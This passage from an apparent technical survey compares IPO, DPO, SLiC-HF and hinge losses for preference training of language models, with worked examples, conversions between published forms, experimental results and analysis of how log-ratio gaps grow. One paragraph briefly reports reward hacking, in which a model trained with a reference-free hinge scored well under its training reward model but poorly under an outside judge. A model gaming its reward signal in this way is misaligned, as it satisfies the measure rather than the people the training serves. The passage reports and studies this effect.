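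The next simulation is harder to interpret. Azar and colleagues set out to show that DPO gives zero probability to a response that never wins, whereas IPO lowers its probability by an amount that depends on τ. The data set, as printed, has only two pairs, a beats b and b beats a, so response c does not appear. At the start of training, the gradients from the two pairs cancel under both losses. The logit of c never receives a gradient, because ρ depends only on the logits of a and b. Random batches of nine can't contain equal numbers of the two pairs, so they would shift the logits of a and b, but the average gradient pulls the two back together, and neither loss should drive the probability of c to zero.

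The text's description would fit a data set with one more pair, in which b beats c. Response c then loses its only comparison, and DPO's optimum gives it zero probability at any β. IPO's optimum gives a and b equal probability and puts c's log-probability 1/(2τ) nats below theirs, so c's probability is 0.32 at τ = 10, 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. A pair missing from the printed data set would therefore plausibly explain the mismatch, and the claim about responses that lose every comparison is correct.

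A last simulation used four responses with these preference probabilities:

| | Beats y_1 | Beats y_2 | Beats y_3 | Beats y_4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y_2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y_3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y_4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The preferences among y_1, y_2 and y_3 form a cycle, and y_4 beats each of them 75 per cent of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at a regularisation strength of 0.1, IPO favoured y_4 and DPO favoured y_1. They attribute the DPO result to y_1's 99 per cent win rate against y_2. They also report that DPO failed to stay near the uniform reference policy as the regularisation strength increased.

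The IPO result agrees with the formula, which gives y_4 a probability of 0.78 and the distribution an entropy of 1.06 bits. The DPO results do not match the exact optimum of the DPO loss. If all pairs are equally common, that optimum reproduces each response's average win rate, so y_4 must come first. At β = 0.1, y_4 would get more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. Because no preference in the table is unanimous, the optimum does approach the reference as β rises. Uneven sampling or a small set of labels might explain the difference, but the paper does not describe how the labels were drawn. At a nominal strength of 0.1, the exact optima of the two losses still differ greatly in spread, though both give y_4 the highest probability.

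### Converting between published forms

Papers write the squared loss in several ways, and the same symbol can stand for different regularisation strengths. Tang and colleagues use (βρ − 1)², which equals β²(ρ − 1/β)². Its minimum is at ρ = 1/β, the same as that of the original form, (ρ − 1/(2τ))², when τ = β/2. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) keeps the original form but writes β instead of τ. Chen, He and colleagues use an inverse parameter in their study of sampling, so a larger value means weaker regularisation.

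| Source | Squared loss | Equivalent τ | Target gap if the parameter is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | (ρ − 1/(2τ))² | τ | 5 nats |
| *Margin Adaptive DPO* | (ρ − 1/(2β))² | β | 5 nats |
| Tang and colleagues | (βρ − 1)² | β/2 | 10 nats |
| Chen, He and colleagues | (ρ − β/2)² | 1/β | 0.05 nats |

Cohere used a strength of 0.03 for its safety specialist, which gives a target of 16.7 nats in the original form and 33.3 nats in Tang and colleagues' form. If the code also divides each log-ratio by the length of its response, the target applies to the average per token. A target of 5 would then require a summed gap of about 1,000 nats between two 200-token responses.

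Even when the losses have the same minimum, the factor β² makes the gradient a hundred times smaller at β = 0.1. Adam largely cancels this factor when the squared loss is the only term, but if the developer adds another loss, such as an SFT term, the factor changes the relative weight of the two.

### Pairs that stay wrongly ranked

IPO trains the model to change the gap from its reference value by a fixed amount, which may be too little to make the preferred response the more probable one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) proves that a pair with zero IPO loss is still in the wrong order whenever the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) nats. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 5 nats. A rejected response that starts 8 nats ahead is about 3,000 times as probable as the preferred one, and it is still 20 times as probable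 when the loss reaches zero.

Differences of this size are common between whole responses, since twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each lower a response's log-probability by about 14 nats. In such a pair, a wrong ranking may reflect length more than a failure to learn which answer is better.

If the labels are unanimous, DPO can in principle overcome any preference the reference model has for the rejected response, because DPO sets no upper limit on the gap it creates between the chosen and rejected responses. It seldom did so in the 2024 experiments by Chen, Malladi and colleagues. They trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs in detail for Pythia 2.8B. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. DPO had mostly widened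 the gap on pairs that were already in the right order.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) similarly describes DPO as a smooth version of a ranking loss whose required margin is negative when the reference disfavours the preferred response. The DPO loss can therefore be low while the rejected response is still more probable. For instance, if the reference favours the rejected response by 8 nats and β = 1, a gap of 5 reduces the DPO loss to 0.007, but the rejected response remains 20 times as probable as the preferred one, as it does under IPO. At that gap, DPO still has a small gradient towards widening it, whereas IPO's gradient is zero.

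Whether the remaining errors matter depends on the developer's aim. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that during one epoch of DPO training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together at first. Once the weights had moved far from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Correcting every pair could therefore move the weights so far that the model writes worse answers. A developer who needs correct rankings could lower τ, which widens the gap for all pairs, or set a separate target for each pair according to the reference model's bias.

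*Margin Adaptive DPO* raises the related objection that IPO sets the same target for a slight preference and an overwhelming one. Compared with a loss that fits the true difference in reward, IPO pushes too hard on close pairs and too little on clear ones. The win-rate formula distinguishes between them only because labels from many comparisons average out. With one label per pair and no similar pairs in the data, a barely better answer and a far better one both get a gap of 1/(2τ).

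Even with complete data, IPO may not favour the response that usually beats each of the others. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 per cent of the time, and B beats C 95 per cent of the time. With equal sampling, and counting a response compared with itself as a tie, B has an average win rate of 63 per cent and A has 53 per cent. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, B therefore ends up 2.7 times as probable as A. DPO also ranks B above A, because with equal sampling it too orders responses by average win rate. Chen, He and colleagues proved that for every fixed way of sampling responses, there is some set of preferences for which IPO fails to favour the response that usually beats each of the others. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, IPO preserves the right order under any sampling.

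### Ratios, levels and repeated rounds

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) object in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that IPO controls the ratio between two probabilities but not their levels. They are right. The earlier three-response example for DPO also applies to IPO, because two models with the same gap have the same loss, no matter how much probability the third response has gained.

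The uniqueness proof for IPO does not resolve this objection, because it requires data covering every response the reference model can produce. One advantage of IPO is that a pair contributes no gradient once its gap reaches the target, so it adds nothing further to any shared fall in the two probabilities, although much of that fall may already have happened. Jiang and colleagues' remedy adds a term that raises the log-probability of the data used to train the reference model, which acts directly on probabilities rather than on the gap between them.

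The limit on the gap also depends on keeping the same reference. In the two-response example at τ = 1, one round of training widens the gap by 0.5 nats. If the developer makes the trained model the new reference and trains again, each round adds another 0.5 nats. After ten rounds the preferred response has a probability of 0.993, the same as after a single round at τ = 0.1.

Training on new data does not by itself remove the limit. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a version of IPO that draws both responses from the current model while keeping the reference fixed. Its solution has the same form as the original's, except that win rates are measured against the model itself, so the gap between two responses still can't exceed 1/τ.

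Chen, He and colleagues analysed what happens when the reference is updated too. They assumed a consistent ranking in which a response is preferred more strongly over those further below it. If each round's model fully replaces the reference, entropy eventually falls from round to round and approaches zero. Partial replacement avoids complete collapse but raises the limit on the gap. For example, if the new reference takes nine tenths of its log-probabilities from the current model and one tenth from the original, the limit rises from 1/τ to 10/τ.

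They then simulated 3,000 rounds on 4,924 sets of four responses, with preference probabilities derived from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer data. Entropy fell to nearly zero as the reference followed the model more closely, or as weaker regularisation was combined with more sampling from the current model. The simulations applied the exact formula to tables of preferences and trained no language model, so they omit the errors of real training and the influence that pairs from different prompts have on each other.

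## Hinge losses in SLiC-HF and later variants

A hinge loss falls linearly as the difference between two responses' scores grows, reaches zero at a chosen margin and stays there. In preference training, the term refers to two objectives. SLiC-HF requires the preferred response to be more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin. The version in common training libraries requires the preferred response to gain a fixed margin over the rejected one relative to the reference model.

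### Two losses under one name

SLiC-HF grew out of Sequence Likelihood Calibration, which ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a human-written text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, ranked them by human preference instead. Their loss is

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_target)

The first part is a ranking term with a margin of δ nats. The second, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy loss used in SFT, which trains the model to give some target text a high probability. The formula does not include the reference model, so only the cross-entropy term keeps the model near its starting point.

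Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, put the reference model into the ranking term and dropped the cross-entropy term:

L_hinge = max(0, 1 − βρ)

This loss reaches zero at ρ = 1/β, so 1/β is its margin in nats. Let g be the preferred response's lead under the reference model, log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l). Its lead under the model being trained is then g + ρ. The SLiC-HF loss therefore reaches zero at ρ = δ − g, which differs from pair to pair, while the reference-normalised hinge reaches zero at ρ = 1/β for every pair.

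The names do not reliably distinguish the two losses. Tang and colleagues list the reference-normalised loss as SLiC and credit it to Zhao and colleagues. Calandriello and colleagues explain that it is a refinement, but also call it the SLiC loss. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers it as "hinge", and PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* implements it with a default strength of 0.1, which means a margin of 10 nats. Shi and colleagues used a further modification on Cohere's Command R models. Results for "SLiC" or "hinge" are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

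### A constant push that stops at the margin

A hinge loss has a corner, where its slope jumps, so its derivative there is a subgradient: any value between the slopes on the two sides. Away from the corner, the ranking term of SLiC-HF has the gradient

−[∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)] if the lead is below δ, and 0 if it is above δ

and the reference-normalised hinge has

−β[∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)] if ρ is below 1/β, and 0 if it is above 1/β

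The hinge loss gives every pair below the margin the same weight, whether it is 0.1 or 50 nats short. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight is 0.50 at a gap of zero, 0.27 at 10 nats and 0.12 at 20 nats, whereas the hinge has full weight up to 10 nats and none beyond that. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the same difference using influence functions, which estimate how training on one pair changes the loss on validation pairs. A pair beyond the margin has exactly zero influence under the hinge, while its influence under DPO only approaches zero.

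The hinge loss is zero for every gap beyond the margin, so unlike IPO, it does not shrink a gap that grows too wide. Updates from other pairs, or the optimiser's momentum, can carry a pair far past the margin.

Disagreement between raters stops training from widening the gap past the margin. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses, with p between 0.5 and 1. Below the margin, the average loss has a slope of −β(2p − 1), so training widens the gap. Above it, only the dissenting labels contribute a gradient, and the slope is β(1 − p), so training narrows the gap. The minimum is at ρ = 1/β for every such p. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the favoured response gets a probability of 0.73 whether 55 or 99 per cent of raters prefer it. DPO at β = 1 would give 0.55 and 0.99. A model trained with the reference-normalised hinge therefore learns which response most raters prefer,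 but not how large the majority is.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks rightly or wrongly

This example uses a margin of 10 nats for both losses, so δ = 10 and β = 0.1. The reference model already gives the preferred response a log-probability 15 nats higher than the rejected response in one pair, and 20 nats lower in another. The table leaves out the cross-entropy term and the influence of other pairs.

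| Reference model's ranking | Loss | Loss at the start | Change in the lead | Final lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by 15 nats | SLiC-HF ranking term | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, by 15 nats | Reference-normalised hinge | 1 | +10 | 25 |
| Wrong, by 20 nats | SLiC-HF ranking term | 30 | +30 | 10 |
| Wrong, by 20 nats | Reference-normalised hinge | 1 | +10 | −10 |

SLiC-HF applies no loss to the correctly ranked pair unless its lead falls below 10 nats. It reverses the wrongly ranked pair, which requires changing the odds by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The reference-normalised hinge changes the odds by a factor of 22,000 for both pairs. This widens the correctly ranked pair's lead, which was already sufficient, and training on the wrongly ranked pair stops while the rejected response is still 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one.

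*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) has to exclude pairs whose SLiC loss is zero from the start, because its analysis of likelihood displacement assumes that the loss initially falls as the preferred response gains. With the reference-normalised hinge, no pair starts at zero loss, because the constant 1 in the formula makes the loss 1 when ρ = 0. Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* analyses a hinge without this constant, in its simplest form max(0, −βρ). That loss is already zero when training starts from the reference model, so almost no learning takes place. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* points out that DPO's smooth curve gets closer to the sharp corner of this hinge as β increases.

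Cho also gives the reference model's lead its own coefficient. Setting it to zero removes the reference model, as in SLiC-HF's ranking term. He uses a separate coefficient because two reference models can rank all responses identically and still differ in how concentrated their probabilities are. A more concentrated reference model has larger leads, and subtracting them in full passes that concentration on to the trained model.

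A two-token example shows the effect on entropy. Each response is a single token, δ and β are both 1, and the reference model gives the preferred token a probability of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1, so entropy is 0.47 bits. SLiC-HF's ranking term leaves entropy unchanged because the preferred token's log-probability is already 2.2 nats higher than the rejected token's, which exceeds the margin δ. The reference-normalised hinge raises the preferred token to 0.96 and lowers entropy to 0.24 bits. If the reference model instead gives the preferred token 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, both losses raise entropy. SLiC-HF moves the preferred token to 0.73, with entropy of 0.84 bits, and the reference-normalised hinge moves it to 0.23, with entropy of 0.78 bits. Hu and colleagues' proof that improving poor regions of the reference also disturbs good ones covers losses built on ρ, so it does not apply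 to SLiC-HF's ranking term.

### The cross-entropy term

The cross-entropy term acts on the tokens of the target text. If training adjusted the logits directly, a step would raise the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, and lower every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Consider three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a step of size 1. If the first token is the target, its probability rises to 0.73 and entropy falls from 1.37 to 1.11 bits. If one of the less likely tokens is the target, its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.47 and entropy rises from 1.37 to 1.48 bits.

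The cross-entropy term therefore limits flattening when the target text already has a high probability under the model. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of target, the human-written summaries from the SFT data and the best-ranked of several summaries sampled from the SFT model. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens at each position, so every token in a sampled target started near the top of the model's distribution. The term keeps probability there instead of letting it spread into the tail.

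Zhao and colleagues compare the cross-entropy term to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but note that it does not need a second copy of the model in memory. They add that earlier work on SLiC found that a KL term performed about as well. However, cross-entropy on a single target per prompt is lowest when the model gives that target a probability of 1, so it protects less against sharpening of the distribution than a KL penalty does.

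In several later papers, the target text is the preferred response. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradients for this version. While the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities is below the margin, the loss pushes the preferred response's log-probability up with strength 1 + λ and the rejected response's down with strength 1. Above the margin, only the upward push on the preferred response remains, with strength λ. Training on the pair therefore continues to counteract likelihood displacement after the gap has reached the margin.

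The reference-normalised hinge has no comparable term, because it depends only on ρ. Developers can restore the term in Hugging Face's trainer by adding an SFT loss on the preferred responses, with a weight they choose.

Liu and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy term because it made little difference to their results. They trained with the hinge loss without a reference model at cross-entropy weights of 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500, and a language-model judge preferred the outputs to the human-written summaries 67.3 to 67.8 per cent of the time. The flat result at 500 is puzzling because cross-entropy should dominate the ranking term at that weight and bring training close to plain SFT, which did far worse than SLiC-HF in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The effective weight may have been much smaller than the nominal one. These win rates do not show whether the cross-entropy term affected spread.

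### The summarisation experiments of 2023

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on 117,000 posts with human-written summaries. In one variant, they then trained this SFT model directly on 64,000 human preferences between summaries written by other models. In the other, they sampled eight summaries per post from the SFT model and compared them in a knockout tournament, which produced seven pairs per post. They chose the winners with an 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on the same human preferences. The margin was 1 nat. The table gives the share of summaries that the ranking model ranked above the human-written ones.

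| Training | Average length (words) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 45.0 |
| Further SFT on human-preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.7 |
| Further SFT on the best-ranked samples | 28.3 | 65.4 |
| SLiC-HF on the human-labelled pairs | 41.0 | 82.9 |
| SLiC-HF on ranked samples, human-written target | 38.0 | 86.2 |
| SLiC-HF on ranked samples, best sample as target | 37.5 | 85.5 |

Human ratings are better evidence than the ranking model's judgements, because the ranking model also labelled the training pairs. On 100 posts, raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73 per cent of the time, the human-written one 13 per cent, and the two SFT models' summaries 5 per cent each. They also preferred SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in 66 per cent of comparisons. But the SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and the two methods did about equally well among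 summaries of similar length.

When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, the ranking loss fell but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspected the cause was that the pairs contained other models' summaries, which differed from what their own model would write. Training on the model's own samples converged reliably. The score of 82.9 per cent comes from a checkpoint they selected with the ranking model, from before the summaries grew too long.

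Liu and colleagues then compared DPO's logistic loss with both hinges, using the same size of model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained each loss on pairs from three sources: the human-labelled data, samples from the SFT model, and samples filtered by rejection sampling to approximate draws from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. All runs used a strength of 0.05, which gives the hinges a margin of 20 nats. The hinge without a reference model therefore has a different margin from SLiC-HF, and it also lacks the cross-entropy term. PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, judged the outputs against the SFT target texts.

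| Task and source of pairs | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge without reference | Reference-normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human-labelled | 67.7% | 60.5% | 66.6% |
| Summaries, SFT samples | 69.0% | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Summaries, filtered samples | 71.9% | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| Dialogue, human-labelled | 24.0% | 15.7% | 22.9% |
| Dialogue, SFT samples | 39.6% | 30.7% | 36.0% |
| Dialogue, filtered samples | 41.0% | 32.6% | 38.6% |

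Adding the reference model to the hinge improved the win rate in all six settings, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. On summaries, the hinge without a reference model had the highest win rates according to the reward model used in training, but the lowest according to PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, a form of over-optimisation. A second, separately trained reward model also favoured that hinge, so this interpretation depends on PaLM 2-L being the better judge.

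The difference between the logistic loss and the reference-normalised hinge is smaller. The logistic loss scored 0.6 to 3.6 points higher in every row, but neither loss consistently received higher human quality ratings. Liu and colleagues also took models trained on Reddit preferences and tested them on news articles. In that test, the reference-normalised hinge scored higher than the logistic loss with both kinds of sampled pairs and lower with human-labelled pairs.

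### Comparisons since 2023

*SimPO* (2024) tuned and compared DPO, IPO and the original SLiC-HF loss, using the preferred response as SLiC-HF's target text. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 questions with those of the model being tested.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 15.1% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
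| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 18.2% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 26.9% |

DPO outperformed SLiC-HF in every comparison but one. SLiC-HF did better on Arena-Hard, a harder set of questions, when both methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The cause of the gap is unclear because the methods differ in the shape of the loss and in their use of a reference model and a cross-entropy term.

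Yan and colleagues found almost no difference between SLiC, DPO and IPO on mathematics. They trained Baichuan2-33B with each method, using a margin of 5 nats and a cross-entropy weight of 0.1 for SLiC. On one test, GPT-4 gave full marks to 29.3 per cent of the SLiC model's answers, 29.9 per cent of the DPO model's and 30.0 per cent of the IPO model's. The researchers also report that DPO did better than SLiC and IPO at writing poems to strict formal rules.

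*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes both the reference model and the cross-entropy term. It applies a hinge to the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, with a threshold between 0 and 1. For two 200-token responses, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 100 nats in total log-probability, compared with 1 nat in SLiC-HF. SimPO applies a logistic loss to the same per-token averages, and RePO's loss is the limit of that loss as β goes to infinity. Models trained with RePO reached win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 51.1 per cent (Llama-3-8B) and 66.6 per cent (Gemma-2-9B), about the same as with SimPO. Between training steps 200 and 400, the share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48 to 58 per cent.

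With no other anchor, the threshold has to limit how far training goes. Wu and colleagues found that raising it first improved the win rate and then reduced it, while the average difference between the responses kept growing. They suggest monitoring that average instead of the KL divergence. But the average would not show a fall in both responses' probabilities, which is worth watching for because *SimPO* reports that a larger target margin lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses under its logistic loss.

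## How the log-ratio gap grows during training

When all the labels for a pair agree, DPO keeps widening the gap indefinitely, while IPO and the reference-normalised hinge stop widening it at a set point. A training run has a limited number of steps, so its final gap also depends on how fast the gap grows. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) solved for the gap as a function of time under DPO and IPO, then measured it in trained models.

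### One pair over time

The calculation follows a single pair under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The gap then changes at the rate

dρ/dt = −c × dL/dρ

where L is the loss and c is the response rate, meaning how fast the gap moves for a given slope of the loss. In a real network c depends on the parameters and changes during training. Holding it constant makes the equation solvable. For DPO it becomes dρ/dt = cβ/(1 + exp(βρ)), and multiplying both sides by β(1 + exp(βρ)) and integrating from ρ = 0 gives the first of these solutions:

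- DPO: βρ + exp(βρ) = 1 + cβ²t
- IPO, with the loss written as (τρ − ½)²: ρ = (1 − exp(−2cτ²t))/(2τ)
- Reference-normalised hinge: ρ = cβt up to 1/β, then constant

Xu and colleagues derived the first two solutions, with c absorbed into the unit of time. They did not cover the hinge loss, whose solution follows directly from its constant slope below the margin. The table evaluates all three solutions at c = 1, β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. These values give IPO and the hinge the same endpoint of 10 nats.

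| Time t | DPO gap (nats) | IPO gap (nats) | Hinge gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 10.0 | 10 |

The log-ratio gaps under DPO and IPO are hard to tell apart until about t = 100, so a short run may show little difference between them. The DPO gap passes 10 nats at t = 272. From then on it grows roughly logarithmically, and each tenfold increase in time adds about 2.3/β nats, or 23 at β = 0.1.

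The endpoints in the table are more meaningful than the speeds, which depend on how the loss is scaled. At τ = 0.05, IPO's original loss, (ρ − 1/(2τ))², is 400 times as large as the form used here. Under gradient flow, it would bring the gap to 8.6 nats by t = 1, though Adam would largely cancel this factor of 400.

When training time is limited, lowering β can widen or narrow the DPO gap. At t = 1,000, the gap is 6.9 nats at β = 1, 21.8 at β = 0.1 and only 4.9 at β = 0.01, where the initial gradient is smallest.

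### Flipped labels

Now suppose that a fraction e of the labels point the wrong way. Averaging the DPO gradient over correct and flipped labels gives

dρ/dt = cβ[σ(−βρ) − e]

The noise subtracts a constant from DPO's weight, so the gap stops growing at log((1 − e)/e)/β. IPO's target shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, to (1 − 2e)/(2τ), but the gap still approaches it at the rate 2cτ². Xu and colleagues proved both results. These limits match the optima already found for raters who disagree, because flipping 20 per cent of the labels has the same effect as an 80 per cent preference. As with disagreeing raters, the hinge's limit stays at 1/β while e is below one half, but the gap grows more slowly, at the rate cβ(1 − 2e).

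| Flipped labels | DPO limit (nats) | IPO limit (nats) | Hinge limit (nats) | Time for the hinge to reach its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 8 | 10 | 125 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 6 | 10 | 167 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 2 | 10 | 500 |

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put label noise at 20 to 40 per cent for both human and machine annotators. Above 27 per cent, the gap's limit is lower under DPO than under the hinge loss at the same β. DPO approaches its limit slowly. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the gap is 16.4 nats at t = 1,000, three quarters of its limit of 22.0.

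Under DPO, the log-ratio gap converges to a finite value only if the same pair or similar pairs have opposing labels. When the network can memorise one label per pair, the gaps for pairs with flipped labels grow without limit in the wrong direction.

Developers can also impose a limit deliberately. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as though it had a probability e of being wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan write its loss in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) as a weighted sum of the DPO losses for the two possible orders of the pair. The gradient weight is again σ(−βρ) − e, so even a pair with a single label has a finite limit. Smoothing can also be combined with real label noise. By the equilibrium formula in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024), adding 10 per cent smoothing to 20 per cent flipped labels has the same effect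 as 26 per cent noise, which lowers DPO's limit at β = 0.1 from 13.9 to 10.5 nats.

Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues recommend, has the opposite effect on the gap. It corrects the loss so that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels, which makes the gap grow without limit again. For one recorded label, the weight is σ(−βρ) + e/(1 − 2e), which never falls below 0.125 at e = 0.1. Under gradient flow, the gap for a pair with one label would therefore eventually widen at a constant speed, faster than under ordinary DPO.

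### Gaps measured in trained models

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on Qwen3-8B, training it through low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network. The training data were 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with verified correct and incorrect solutions. Each update used four examples, and the optimiser was AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.00002. Both β and τ were 0.1, and this value of τ puts IPO's target gap at 5 nats.

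By step 2,000 the DPO gap had reached 1,540 nats, while the IPO gap oscillated around 5. (A table in the paper's appendix lists the 1,540 figure under step 3,000 instead.) If each problem supplied one pair, 2,000 steps would amount to 16 passes through the data, much longer than a typical preference-training run. The exact DPO figure also depends heavily on the random seed. At step 1,000, four seeds gave DPO gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats, while the IPO gap stayed between 4.9 and 7.1. In six other models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, the gap reached 204 to 629 nats with DPO and 0.5 to 7.2 with IPO.

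The researchers then repeated the comparison on larger and different problem sets: the full MATH training data, GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, MBPP's short programming tasks, and 30 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest.

| Data | Steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO, 10% flipped | IPO, clean labels | IPO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted limit | – | none | 22 | 5 | 4 |
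| MATH (11,600 examples) | 3,000 | 465 | 44 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (7,000) | 3,000 | 257 | 41 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| MBPP (374) | 1,000 | 160 | 46 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AIME (30) | 3,000 | 15 | 8.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

DPO's gap is much wider than IPO's in every row, and flipping labels always reduces DPO's gap. The evidence that IPO reaches its target is weaker. On the full MATH data, IPO's gap ended at 0.4 nats, less than a tenth of the target, and flipping labels raised the gap when it should have fallen by a fifth.

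A sweep over τ on clean data gives IPO's target more support:

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1/(2τ) (nats) | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured gap (nats) | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The average error is 33 per cent, mostly from the last two columns. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall at τ = 0.01 to the limit of 1,000 steps, which is plausible. The step limit can't explain the shortfall at τ = 0.1, because a model with enough steps to reach a gap of 46 nats also has enough to reach one of 5. Variation between seeds or interference between pairs is a more likely cause.

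In the label-noise runs on the 500 problems, DPO's gap fell from 1,041 nats with clean labels to 114, 97 and 64 with 5, 10 and 20 per cent of labels flipped. The formula gives 29, 22 and 14 at β = 0.1. Replacing β with a fitted value 4.4 times smaller gives 130, 97 and 61, close to the measurements. The formula therefore gives roughly the right dependence on noise, but its scale has to be fitted. The fitted factor was about 1.9 on the full-size data, and predicting it in advance remains an open problem.

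They also added label smoothing to SimPO's loss. After 5,000 steps on 60,000 pairs, the gap was 1,605 nats with 1 per cent smoothing and 341 with 20 per cent. These runs do not establish their conclusion that any smoothing creates a finite limit. Without smoothing, they report a gap of more than 500 nats that was still growing, which is lower than the gap in several smoothed runs. The predicted limit, 29 nats at 5 per cent smoothing, also applies to the average per token. If the measured 832 nats is a total over 200-token responses, the average is about 4 nats, well below the limit.

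### Why real gaps outrun the equation

The DPO equation can't explain a gap of 1,540 nats at β = 0.1. With c = 1, it would reach that gap only at about t = 10⁶⁹, and no reasonable value of c would make t realistic. The early growth doesn't look logarithmic either. In one run with two responses per prompt, the gap was 11 nats at step 50 and 156 at step 300. Growth under the equation always slows, so six times as many steps should give at most six times the gap, but the gap grew fourteenfold. A learning rate that rises over the first 50 steps, as in the main experiments, would account for much of the excess, though only if the gap grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate summed over steps.

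Adam would produce growth of that kind. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyses the optimiser on a linear classifier trained on all its data at once. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient plus a small stability constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. While the gradient is much larger than this constant, the size of a step hardly depends on the gradient, so a shrinking DPO weight does not slow training. Growth becomes logarithmic only once the gradient is small compared with the constant. For a single pair at β = 0.1, the DPO weight falls to 10⁻⁸ at a gap of about 184 nats. This is only a rough guide to language models, whose networks are not linear and whose batches change at every step.

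Xu and colleagues argue that Adam only speeds up or slows down time in their equation. A positive change of speed can't create or remove a point where the gradient is zero, so their distinction between bounded and unbounded gaps still holds. They accept that the logarithmic growth rate may not hold under Adam.

Even Adam does not explain how a pair's gap grows from 184 nats to 1,540. At 1,540 nats the DPO weight is about 10⁻⁶⁷, too small for the 32-bit numbers common in training to represent, so the pair's own loss no longer changes the gap. Updates for other pairs still change it because all pairs share the same parameters. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) derives a version of the gap equation in which every training pair affects the gap of every other. For linear models, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*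 that growth along the maximum-margin direction is proportional to log t. Under DPO, the gaps of the hardest pairs in this linear case therefore grow like log(t)/β. The gap of an easy pair five times as far from the boundary grows five times as fast, even though the pair's own gradient is nearly zero.

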